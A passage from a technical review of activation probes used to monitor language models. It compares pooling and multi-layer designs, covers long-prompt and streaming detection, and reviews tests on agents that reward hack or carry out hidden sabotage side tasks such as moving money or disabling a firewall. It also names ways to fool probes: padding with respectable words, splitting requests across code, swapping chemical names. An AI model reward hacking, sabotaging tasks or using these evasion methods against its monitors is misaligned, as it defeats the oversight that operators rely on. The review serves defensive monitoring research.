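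They trained the probes on layer 31 of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on six outside datasets: chatbot conversations, tool-use tasks, medical records, doctor-patient conversations, texts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o labelled these datasets too, and people who checked the labels largely agreed with them. Half the examples in each test set were high-stakes.

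The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with only small differences between them. The attention probe had the highest average AUROC on the development data (above 0.95), and the softmax probe was slightly ahead on the final test data. The last-token probe was consistently poor. The top three are the ones that use every token, as one would expect if the evidence is spread over the whole conversation. The maximum and rolling maximum probes came close to them only on the doctor-patient conversations (just 86 examples), perhaps because specific words reveal the stakes there.

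This fits the first row of the simple model, but a last-token probe might have done better at a layer chosen for it. McKenzie and colleagues chose one layer for all six rules, and the layer sweep they show used the mean probe.

The mean probe outperformed the others on small training sets, while the attention and softmax probes needed more examples to reach their best scores. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting to the synthetic data improved the probes noticeably.

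At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of positive cases overall, and its catch rate was low on every test set except the medical records. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter, with a much higher false positive rate and a language model checking the uncertain cases. When a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model checked the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain, the combination did as well as that model checking every case.

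### Different rules for different behaviours

Bajwa and Poesio tested last-token, mean and attention pooling on three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. These are the AUROCs on data unlike the training data:

| Probe | High-stakes conversations | Sycophancy about arithmetic | Deception in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.687 | 0.879 | 0.669 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.737 | 0.802 | 0.654 |
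| Logistic regression, last token | 0.686 | 0.847 | 0.554 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.774 | 0.825 | 0.706 |
| Attention probe | 0.755 | 0.861 | 0.657 |

On high-stakes conversations, all three probes that read every token beat both last-token probes, as in the larger model. The pattern reverses for sycophancy. The replies follow a template, such as "I think 18 - 12 = 5", and a sycophantic reply usually differs from an honest one only in its final word or number. An average mixes that difference with nearly a dozen tokens that are the same in both replies, whereas the last token comes just after the answer.

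The gap is wider at a strict 1% false positive rate, where the difference-of-means probe on the last token caught 20% of the sycophantic replies about arithmetic and the other four caught between 2% and 5%. The last token did best even though Bajwa and Poesio had chosen the layer using averaged activations.

The sycophancy probes weren't tested to see whether they detect agreement with a false claim or merely an answer that repeats the user's. Such repetition is also visible at the end of the reply, so the doubt is more about what the probe detects than where it should read.

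The attention probe came second on both behaviours. In one sycophantic reply, it put 38% of its weight on the word that repeated the user's answer, whereas equal weighting across a dozen tokens would give each about 8%. Learned weights are therefore a reasonable choice for a builder who doesn't know which tokens contain the evidence but has enough data to train them.

Deception in role-play fits the rule less well. Averaging raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.554 to 0.706 but slightly lowered that of difference of means, which suggests that the location of the evidence isn't all that matters. The training data may explain the difference, since they contain only about 245 pairs, with replies that break off mid-sentence. Logistic regression on a single token could easily have learned accidental features of each reply's last word, and averaging over several words would weaken those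 features. The test set and the training method can therefore favour different pooling rules.

### When the last token is enough

Several other comparisons favour the last token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested pooling on two tasks in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The tasks were to distinguish true from false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and positive from negative reviews.

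On the true and false answers, the last token had an AUROC of 0.957 to 0.969. The mean was lower by 0.007 to 0.016, and the maximum by 0.051 to 0.101. On the reviews, the mean was higher than the last token by 0.006 to 0.015 in all three models, but none of these differences were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rule predicts this pattern because an answer's truth can't be judged until the answer is complete, while the opinion in a review is spread throughout.

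The maximum did worst on both tasks, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Sadeghi and Becker calculated the probe's weights from last-token activations and then applied them to every token. Activations in the middle of a text have different averages and spreads, so the highest score could come from a token that those weights don't fit well. McKenzie and colleagues ran a fairer test by using the maximum during training as well, and it still did worse than the mean on most datasets.

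*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested difference-of-means probes for compliance across 20 domains. Probes that read the last token had an average AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.932 for the mean over the reply's tokens, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. No text was longer than 512 tokens, so truncation can't explain the differences.

The detection mask mattered more here than the choice between the mean and the last token. Leaving the prompt out of the mean raised AUROC by 0.078, and switching from the reply's mean to its last token added another 0.020. Under causal attention, the prompt's activations can't reflect the reply, so including them in the mean dilutes the evidence about what the model wrote.

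Averaging also worked better on generated tokens than on prompt tokens in a study outside safety research. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model describe the scenes in image captions. They measured how well similarities between the model's activations matched similarities between the images, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410, better than any single generated token. The average over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the prompt's end. Early prompt tokens have little context, while every generated token comes after the full caption. If the same holds for safety probes, averaging should help more on replies than on prompts.

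Pooling doesn't help on every reply, however. Boxo and colleagues, whose probes distinguished arguments for right answers from arguments for wrong ones, read only the final position because combining positions lowered their probes' performance. Long replies like these may still contain few informative tokens, because an argument for a wrong answer can consist largely of true sentences that don't support its conclusion. The mean would then dilute the evidence from the informative tokens. This explanation is a guess, though it fits the simple model.

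### When learned weights fail

An attention probe could in principle find the informative tokens by itself, but it has to learn two things at once: which tokens matter and what to look for in them. Let $f$ be the pooled score. The effect of a small change in one token's attention score is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial q_i} = \alpha_i\,(v_i - f)$$

With equal weights in the six-token example, this is 0.69 for the fourth token and −0.14 for each of the others. If the text is labelled harmful, training will raise the fourth token's attention score and lower the rest. This works only because the fourth token already has a high value. Early in training, the values are close to random, so the probe may put its weight on uninformative words. Correcting this then takes many harmful examples.

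Bakker and Louizos found that this is a problem when harmful examples are rare. They described each token of a reply by the angles between its activation and the activations of 600 reference prompts, a method that lets developers move a probe from one model to another. Unsafe replies were a small minority of the training data, and attention pooling on these features was consistently and substantially worse than taking the mean.

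Giving both classes equal total weight in training narrowed the gap considerably, which suggests that the rarity of positives was part of the cause. The same change didn't generally improve the mean probes, which don't have to learn token weights. Attention pooling still did worse overall, and on one dataset it fell furthest behind on long replies, where there are more tokens to choose from. On ordinary activations, which most safety probes use, attention pooling came close to mean pooling. The failure therefore seems to come from rare positives combined with unusual features, and isn't evidence against attention probes in general.

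Learned weights can also overfit the training data. In Bajwa and Poesio's high-stakes experiment, the attention probe was the best of the five on held-out examples of the same kind as the training data. Its AUROC was 0.996, compared with 0.993 for logistic regression on the mean, and at a 1% false positive rate it caught 94% of cases, compared with 86%. On real conversations, the mean had the higher AUROC, 0.774 compared with 0.755, and both probes caught less than 8% of cases at the same false positive rate. A builder who compared pooling rules only on the held-out examples would have chosen the attention probe and expected it to catch nearly all cases.

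In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, an attention probe misclassified a prompt as low-stakes. The word "jammer" had a high value, but the probe's attention was strongest on "research" and "purposes", which had low values. Someone trying to evade such a probe could add respectable words that attract its attention. Harmless padding can also lower the score. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary followed by instructions for harassing people on the street.

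### Training with a label for each token

All these probes learn from labels for whole texts. One method gives every token the label of its text, trains on the tokens separately and averages their scores afterwards. The forum post *Try training token-level probes* compares this method with others and shows why it can fail. Its data consist of questions with a right and a wrong answer, such as "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence ending in "London". The two answers have identical activations up to the final word, but their tokens have opposite labels. No probe can separate these identical tokens, and training a probe to do so distorts its weights. Training on the average activation or on the last token worked much better.

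The post's main experiment labels each token instead. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku marked the tokens that made each wrong answer false, so only "London" counted as positive. The author then trained a logistic regression on activations from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, using about 100 questions with usable labels. On held-out examples, the probe mostly gave high scores to the false words and low scores to everything else. It made some mistakes on numbers and on names that span several tokens.

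These labels also helped to classify whole answers. A score built from individual tokens, using only 114 labelled statements, beat the mean probe, which used more than 600. The two probes had different test sets, and the author used the test data to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The probe did poorly in a brief trial on factual statements in another format.

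*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* also used labels on specific tokens to train its probes for invented names, and the probes worked on long replies from much larger models. Token labels are most useful for properties that can appear in just a few words, such as a false name or a line of code with a planted flaw. High stakes often can't be traced to a few words, so it isn't clear which tokens an annotator should mark.

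Even for single facts, the token an annotator marks may come too early for a probe. In "The human heart has two chambers", the error is "two", but a probe can detect it only at "chambers" or later, since "two atria" would have been true. When the model writes the text itself, its activation at "two" might already reflect what it is about to write. The post's experiments used text written by another model, which rules out this signal.

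## Long inputs and text scored while it is being written

A pooling rule that works on a paragraph can fail on a long document. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and a harmful request may take up only a sentence or two. Averaging over so many tokens dilutes the request's signal, while taking the maximum lets any harmless token cause a false alarm if it scores high enough. A probe meant to stop a harmful reply also has to judge it before the model has finished writing it.

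### Dilution and false spikes

Suppose a harmful passage has 50 tokens that each score +4, and every other token in the text scores −1. In a text of $n$ tokens, the mean is

$$\frac{50 \cdot 4 - (n - 50)}{n} = \frac{250}{n} - 1$$

The mean is +0.25 in a 200-token text and −0.9975 in a 100,000-token text, and it turns negative once the text is longer than 250 tokens. Lowering the threshold would not fix this at 100,000 tokens. A harmless text would score −1 in this example, so the threshold would have to fall between −1 and −0.9975, and the means of real documents differ by much more than that. For example, a harmless manual on network security would probably have a higher mean than a cookbook with a bomb recipe in the middle.

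Dilution lowers accuracy on texts of ordinary length too. On the short texts in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, averaging over all tokens did significantly worse than reading only the last token in 15 of 20 domains. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares probes for hallucinations in long factual answers. On Mistral-Nemo's answers, taking the maximum over tokens beat taking the mean by 0.081 AUROC with a limit of 256 tokens and by 0.121 with a limit of 1,024.

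The maximum has the opposite weakness. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 happens to score above the threshold, independently of the others. The share of harmless texts that raise a false alarm is then

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^n$$

If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a spike in the probe's score, at least one spike would occur in 0.2% of texts of 200 tokens, 63% of texts of 100,000 tokens and over 99.9% of texts of 900,000 tokens. Real spikes tend to cluster, for example where a document repeats the same alarming word, so the true share would be lower, but it would still rise with length.

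A higher threshold can control false spikes. If harmless token scores followed a bell curve, keeping false alarms to 1% of texts would require a threshold 3.9 standard deviations above the average for 200-token texts and 5.2 for 100,000-token texts. A strongly harmful passage could still exceed the higher threshold. But the builder needs long harmless texts to find the right threshold, because one set on short texts will be too low for long ones.

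### Exponential moving averages

Both problems become smaller if the probe averages over a short stretch of text and then takes the highest of those averages. A rolling mean does this with a fixed window. In their 2025 work on cheap jailbreak detectors, Cunningham and colleagues used an exponential moving average, which updates a single running value at each token:

$$m_t = \alpha\, p_t + (1 - \alpha)\, m_{t-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t m_t$$

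Here $p_t$ is the score of token $t$, converted to a probability, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Each new token halves the influence of the earlier ones, so the latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight. In the example above, the probabilities are 0.98 for a harmful token and 0.27 for a harmless one. One token at +4 raises the running value from 0.27 to 0.63, and five in a row raise it to 0.96, regardless of the text's length.

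Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe as an ordinary mean probe and used the moving average only at test time. The training data were about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The test data included jailbreaks written by red-teamers and requests disguised in ways that did not appear in training. The researchers measured performance at low false positive rates with a version of AUROC that covers only rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives more weight to the lower ones.

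The mean probe did worse than the smallest language-model classifier, which needs about 0.6% as much computation as the monitored model. With the moving average, the probe did better than a classifier that needs 2% and worse than one that needs 9%. That is about as well as a probe that reads the model's response to an appended question. The two versions had the same weights, so the mean probe had learned to recognise harmful tokens but lost the signal when it averaged over tokens. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the loss to long inputs, although their comparison combines prompts of different lengths.

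### Trained on short prompts, tested on a million tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tests probes on much longer inputs. The probes were trained to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks, which is hard because a request to find a vulnerability can look much like a request to exploit one. They read activations from the layer halfway through the model. The training set had about 3,200 prompts, and the single-message attacks in it were each under 10,000 tokens long.

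To make long harmless prompts, the researchers added related code repositories to coding requests until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. For long attacks, they put a harmful request before the code, after it or just before the last repository. They trained the main probes and set the thresholds without any long texts, so the test measured whether both would work on prompts roughly a hundred times longer.

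Kramár and colleagues designed two pooling rules for this purpose. Both start by passing each token's activation through a small neural network. They then use several heads, each with its own learned weights, so that different heads can look for different evidence. The first rule, MultiMax, takes the highest value that each of its $H$ heads gives to any token and adds them up:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_i v_{h,i}$$

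The second, the rolling attention probe, takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest. For one head, with the values $v_i$ and attention scores $q_i$ of an ordinary attention probe, the formula is

$$f_{\text{rolling}} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{i=t-9}^{t} e^{q_i} v_i}{\sum_{i=t-9}^{t} e^{q_i}}$$

The 50-token passage in the earlier example would score +4 in a text of any length, because each token shares the weight with only nine others. The window only partly protects against false spikes. A window with one token at +4 and nine at −1 would score −0.5 if all ten had equal attention, but about +2.5 if the first token's attention score were 3 higher than the others'.

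| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, with long training texts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The mean probe flagged 0.87% of long attacks and 0.5% of long harmless prompts, so it barely distinguished them. The attention probe also failed, although it could in principle have learned to ignore the surrounding code. Training on short texts does little to teach this. Suppose each harmful token's attention score is 5 higher than that of every other token. In the 200-token example, the harmful passage gets 98% of the weight and the text scores 3.9. If the training texts already score this high, learning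 a larger difference would barely reduce the training loss. But in the 100,000-token example, the same difference gives the passage only 7% of the weight, and the text scores −0.65.

The attention probe may have failed partly because its threshold was too high. It raised no false alarms on 812 long harmless prompts, so a lower threshold might have caught more attacks while adding few false alarms. Kramár and colleagues present MultiMax as a way to reduce attention probes' false alarms on long inputs, but in their main results the attention probe's problem is missed attacks. MultiMax missed fewer attacks than the attention probe but raised some false alarms.

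The rolling attention probe seems better than MultiMax, not just set to a different trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. Kramár and colleagues also report results with missed attacks counted one-fifth as heavily, which favours higher thresholds. MultiMax then missed 3.90% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 3.33% of harmless prompts, both worse than the rolling probe's figures in the table. These percentages are less precise than they look, because the miss rates for probes trained on short texts are consistent with a test set of only 231 long attacks. With the original weighting, that would mean the rolling probe missed seven and MultiMax missed one.

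The researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to improve an ordinary attention probe. The best of about 2,500 designs also took maximums over the tokens. It missed 4.76% of long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.72% of long harmless prompts. The search used some long texts to compare designs, so its result is weaker evidence that a probe developed only on short texts would work on long ones.

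The last row of the table shows that long training texts also solve the problem, but at 22 times the training cost. The activations are too large to keep in the memory of the chips that train the probe. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the activations for a million-token text take up about 8 gigabytes at one layer. A developer who needs only one probe might accept this cost, but it is harder to justify in a search over thousands of designs.

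Real prompts differ from training prompts in more than length, and no probe did best across all the differences. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories, the rolling attention probe missed 42% of them and the moving-average probe missed 14%. But the moving-average probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 11% for the rolling probe. On ordinary classification datasets, where training and test texts were alike, a plain attention probe was slightly more accurate than either new design. Of the three language models that read the prompts as text, only the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, did much worse on long attacks. It missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% and 6%.

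### Judging a reply before it is finished

Kramár and colleagues monitored only prompts, and some attacks are hard to recognise from the prompt alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that split a harmful question among functions in a codebase and ask the model to reassemble it. Each piece looks harmless, and the question often becomes detectable only when the model starts to respond and puts the pieces together. Other attacks ask the model to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so the reply makes sense only when read with the prompt.

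Cunningham and colleagues therefore judged the prompt together with as much of the reply as the model had written so far. They first tried this with a fine-tuned language model. People paid to break it found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an earlier system with separate classifiers for prompts and replies. The rate was lower, as expected, though the counts are small. A probe can make the same judgement with far less computation.

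Training such a probe is difficult because the label describes the complete exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two exchanges that begin with the same harmless chemistry question, after which one turns to making a weapon. Like the answers ending in "Paris" and "London", they have identical activations until they diverge, but opposite labels. If $p$ is the probe's probability of harm during the shared opening, the ordinary loss at each token there is

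$$-\log p - \log(1 - p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.5$. More generally, if a share $r$ of the training exchanges with this opening turn harmful, the best value is $p = r$. This is a sensible forecast of how the exchange will end, but a monitor that blocks replies needs to know whether anything harmful has appeared yet. The forecast would also be far too high on real traffic if harmful exchanges are much more common in the training data.

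Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They first replaced each token's score with the average over that token and the 15 before it:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} s_{t-k}$$

A rolling mean reduces the effect of a single high-scoring token, but it also delays the alarm slightly. If harmful tokens score +4 and the tokens before them score −1, the average becomes positive at the fourth harmful token and exceeds 2 at the tenth.

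The second change was to give more weight to the loss at positions where the probe's score is high:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\, \ell\big(y, \bar{z}_t\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the ordinary logistic-regression loss for the exchange's label $y$, and the temperature $\tau$ is 1. The table compares the weighted loss with a plain average for an exchange with three positions, whose averaged scores are −4, −4 and +3.

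| Exchange | Plain average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the harm at the third position | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless, with a false alarm at the third position | 1.03 | 3.04 |

In the harmful exchange, the plain average penalises the probe for correctly giving the harmless opening a low score, while the weighted loss gives the opening almost no weight. In the harmless exchange, the weighted loss concentrates on the false alarm, as it should, because a single alarm is enough to block the rest of a reply. Weighting by the absolute value of the score wouldn't work, since it would penalise confident, correct scores on harmless openings.

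The weights depend on how scores compare within one exchange. If every position in a harmful exchange has a low score, the positions get similar weights and training raises all their scores. The loss therefore requires a high score in the exchange, but it can be at any position. This method resembles the softmax pooling rule that McKenzie and colleagues tested, but it weights losses instead of token scores and keeps a separate score at every position.

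To test the changes, Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4, using activations from every layer. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then ran the probes on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons of mass destruction. Each change alone made the attacks succeed less often, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones.

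The combination also beat a loss based on the highest probability so far. That loss matches how a monitor works, because one alarm is enough to stop the reply. But only the highest-scoring position affects the weights at each training step, which can make training difficult. Even when the maximum was introduced gradually during training, this loss performed worse than the combination.

The best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. This figure may be too low because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point, even after the model had written part of a harmful answer. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the language-model classifiers did.

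In use, the probe replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average. This requires storing one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. An attention probe can also run token by token, despite its weighted average over the whole text. Kramár and colleagues show that its score $A_n$ after $n$ tokens follows from the previous score:

$$A_n = A_{n-1} + \beta_n\,(v_n - A_{n-1}), \qquad \beta_n = \frac{e^{q_n}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{q_i}}$$

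For each head, the monitor only has to store the score and the running total in the denominator. This formula has the same form as the exponential moving average, with $\beta_n$ in place of the fixed $\alpha$. With equal attention scores, $\beta_n$ is $1/n$, so dilution increases as the reply gets longer, and the 100,000th token moves the score by only 1/100,000 of the difference between its value and the current score. With a fixed $\alpha$, the monitor responds as quickly at the end of a long text as at the beginning.

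Anthropic tried the streaming probe on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, as the first stage of a larger system. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned language model, and the system refused 0.05% of queries based on the combined score. In about 198,000 attempts to break the system, red-teamers found one serious vulnerability. This result is for the combined system, so it doesn't show how well the probe would do alone.

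### Transcripts of AI agents

An AI agent's transcript can run to millions of tokens, and the operator may want to stop the agent partway through. One reason is reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by finding the answer key. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports such behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs by Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agent benchmarks. Its examples include reasoning about hidden tests and copying solutions from memory, so the figures cover behaviour milder than deliberate sabotage.

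Goodfire found a direction in the activations by taking a difference of means on simple synthetic code examples. It reports that probes for this signal catch reward hacking that language models reading the agent's chain of thought miss, and that the probes generalize well beyond their training data. To check what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One describes computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another describes an image-processing system that hid information it would need later.

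These examples suggest that the direction represents cheating in general and not just a pattern in code. They also suggest a source of false spikes. Both texts describe cheating by someone or something else, and an agent could read or write similar text while doing honest work, such as fixing a flawed benchmark. In a transcript of a million tokens, a monitor that relied on the highest score could easily flag such a passage.

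Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, follows the path of a coding model's activations as it writes, instead of pooling separate token scores. The method learns a small set of variables that summarise the activations and how they change. Qu prepared the monitor on an early version of the model, without any model-written examples of reward hacking. Reinforcement learning later made the hacking more common, and the unchanged monitor still detected and located it. The paths moved from solving the problem to reasoning about an exploit and then to carrying it out, so a reviewer could see which part of a long transcript to read.

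## Reading several layers at once

Most of the probes described so far read a single layer, which the builder had to choose. The model computes all its layers anyway, so a probe can read several or all of them with little extra computation. Such a probe receives several vectors for each token and has to turn them into one score.

### Four ways to combine layers

Suppose a probe reads $L$ layers with $d$ numbers in each activation. There are four main ways to combine them:

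| Method | What goes in | What training has to find | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining end to end | One long vector of $L \times d$ numbers | One weight for each number | One score |
| Averaging scores | $L$ separate vectors | A separate probe for each layer | $L$ scores, then their average |
| Learned layer weights | $L$ separate vectors | How much each layer counts, and one probe for the result | One vector of $d$ numbers, then a score |
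| Attention over the grid | The vectors of every token at every layer | Which tokens and layers to combine, and how | One score |

Joining and averaging are more alike than the table suggests. A linear probe on the joined vector computes

$$s = w_1 \cdot h^1 + w_2 \cdot h^2 + \dots + w_L \cdot h^L + b$$

and the average of $L$ linear probes has the same form. The difference is in the training. With averaging, each layer's weights have to classify the examples alone. With joining, training sets all the weights together, so one layer can correct another.

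Imagine that a direction at layer 8 measures how much a text is about chemistry, and that the best direction at layer 20 measures chemistry plus harm:

| Text | Layer 8 | Layer 20 | Average | Layer 20 minus layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, about chemistry | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Harmful, about chemistry | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Harmless, about cooking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, about cooking | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

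Layer 20 alone and the average of the two layers both rank the harmless chemistry text above the harmful cooking text. Subtracting layer 8 from layer 20 removes the effect of topic and separates the harmful texts from the harmless ones perfectly. A joined probe can learn this subtraction by giving layer 8 a negative weight.

Such subtractions are especially useful because the residual stream is a running sum. If $h^0$ is the token's starting vector and $\Delta^m$ is what layer $m$ added, the joined probe's score (leaving out $b$) equals

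$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l \cdot h^l = u_1 \cdot h^0 + \sum_{m=1}^{L} u_m \cdot \Delta^m, \qquad u_m = \sum_{l=m}^{L} w_l$$

A probe that reads all the layers together can weight each layer's addition separately, whereas a probe on one layer has to apply the same weights to every addition up to that layer. The combined probe can therefore detect evidence that one layer adds and a later layer cancels.

### Every layer of Claude Sonnet 4

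*Constitutional Classifiers++* has the most direct test of extra layers. Cunningham and colleagues compared a streaming probe that joins the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 with versions that read fewer layers. On the same weapons-related attacks as before, the full probe let through about 1.4%, and probes with fewer layers consistently let through more.

This result covers one task on one model, but it is informative because the thresholds were strict enough to flag only 0.1% of ordinary conversations. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments on a different Claude model, linear probes for jailbreaks worked about equally well right up to the final layer. If single layers of Claude Sonnet 4 are also about equally good, the full probe did better because it combined layers, not because it included an unusually good one.

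Reading every layer costs little while the model is running. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number it reads, so the cost per token is

$$2 \times L \times d$$

Cunningham and colleagues use Google's Gemma 3 27B as an example and assume it has 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation. A probe that reads every layer then needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter model that reads the same text needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. The probe can add each layer's contribution to its score as soon as the model has computed that layer, so it doesn't have to store the activations from all the layers as one long vector.

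Training on joined activations takes far more storage than training on a single layer. At two bytes per number, the joined activations in this example take up 377 kilobytes per token, or about 7.5 gigabytes for an exchange of 20,000 tokens, compared with 164 megabytes for a single layer. Reading a handful of layers spread through the model is a compromise between the two.

### Six layers and four probe designs

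Hollinsworth and colleagues made that compromise in *Telling FIBS*, which compares four designs on some of the largest open-weight models. Their training set, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood that the conversation itself exposes.

The transcripts come from 28 families, none with more than 8,000 transcripts, so that no single type dominates. About 76% reuse existing datasets and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" with a true or false answer. Another 18% come from settings in which models lie, such as deception games or prompts that pressure them to mislead the user. The rest cover special cases, including assistants that misreport a tool's result. In a check with Claude Fable 5, an estimated 0.74% of the labels were wrong. Most of the transcripts are artificial, and models other than the probed one wrote nearly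 all of them.

All four designs read the same six layers, at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth. Two of them read only the last token of the answer:

- The linear ensemble trains one linear probe per layer, converts each score to a probability and averages the six results.
- The MLP ensemble does the same with a small neural network for each layer. The network has 256 hidden units, so it can detect combinations of features that a weighted sum would miss.

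The other two read every token in the final user and assistant turns. When a question is appended to the transcript, these turns contain only the question and a short answer, so even these designs don't read a long transcript directly.

The covariance-based probe joins the six vectors at each token and compresses the result in two separate ways, each of which gives 64 numbers. It averages the first set over the $n$ tokens. From the second set, $g_t$, it computes how the numbers vary together:

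$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (g_t - \bar g)(g_t - \bar g)^\top$$

A linear classifier then takes the averages and 256 learned summaries of the covariance $C$ as input. The covariance can distinguish texts that have the same average. Suppose one text has two tokens with features (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both average (0.5, 0.5), but the covariance between the two features is +0.25 in the first text and −0.25 in the second. So this probe could detect that two features tend to occur at the same token, which a mean probe can't do.

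The axial probe is a small transformer that treats the activations as a grid of tokens and layers. It compresses each activation vector to 256 numbers and passes the grid through four blocks. Each block first applies attention from each token to earlier tokens at the same layer, then applies attention across layers at each token. This takes less computation than attention over the whole grid at once. For 30 tokens and six layers, it needs 6 × 30² + 30 × 6² = 6,480 comparisons instead of 180 × 180 = 32,400.

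### Tests on agents that sabotage their task

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the probes on FIBS and then used them to monitor AI agents in two test environments, SHADE-Arena (office-style tasks such as paying bills) and BashArena (system administration tasks). In some runs, the agent's system prompt also included a hidden side task, such as sending money to another account or disabling a firewall. The probes scored every step. Steps from the agent's first move on the side task onward counted as positive, while earlier steps and all steps in honest runs counted as negative. Each agent had 700 planned runs on 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios and 3,140 on 628 BashArena tasks.

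The probes' main AUROCs were 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read the agent's actions as text. The gap was much wider at a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, on BashArena runs by Qwen3.5-397B, the covariance-based probe caught 73% of positive steps, while Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 35% and Qwen3.5-397B caught 42% when it monitored its own actions.

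The probes had one advantage in this comparison. The text monitors couldn't see the agent's system prompt, but the agent's activations can reflect it, including the instructions for the side task. Recognising those instructions wouldn't be enough for a high score, because steps before the agent acted on them counted as negative. But it could help a probe tell sabotage runs from honest ones, which supplied a large share of the negative steps.

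On most of the larger models, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other on SHADE-Arena. Kimi K3 was the exception:

| Design | Tokens read | Trained numbers, Kimi K3 | AUROC, Kimi K3 | Steps caught at 1% false positives, Kimi K3 | Same, Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | One | 43,014 | 0.89 | 16% | 46% |
| MLP ensemble | One | 11.0 million | 0.94 | 31% | 39% |
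| Covariance-based | Final two turns | 5.5 million | 0.98 | 65% | 29% |
| Axial | Final two turns | 8.1 million | 0.98 | 61% | 30% |

Every design read the same six layers, so these results give little evidence about how many layers to read and more about how to use them. On Kimi K3, replacing linear probes with small neural networks raised AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 with the same inputs. The covariance-based and axial probes did better still with fewer trained parameters than the MLP ensemble, so size alone doesn't explain their lead. They read more tokens and combine the layers during training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

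Differences in training may account for part of the gap. The ensembles worked best at the highest learning rate Hollinsworth and colleagues tried, and their losses were still falling at that point, so higher rates might have improved them. Tuning the MLP ensemble's settings on Kimi K3 would have raised its validation AUROC on that model from 0.917 to 0.946. Hollinsworth and colleagues ruled out one other cause, Kimi K3's chat template, which keeps the agent's earlier reasoning in the context. Keeping that reasoning for Nemotron-3 didn't give the multi-token designs a lead there.

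On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the simplest design caught the most steps at a 1% false positive rate. Reading more tokens with a more flexible probe is therefore not always better, even with 153,000 training examples.

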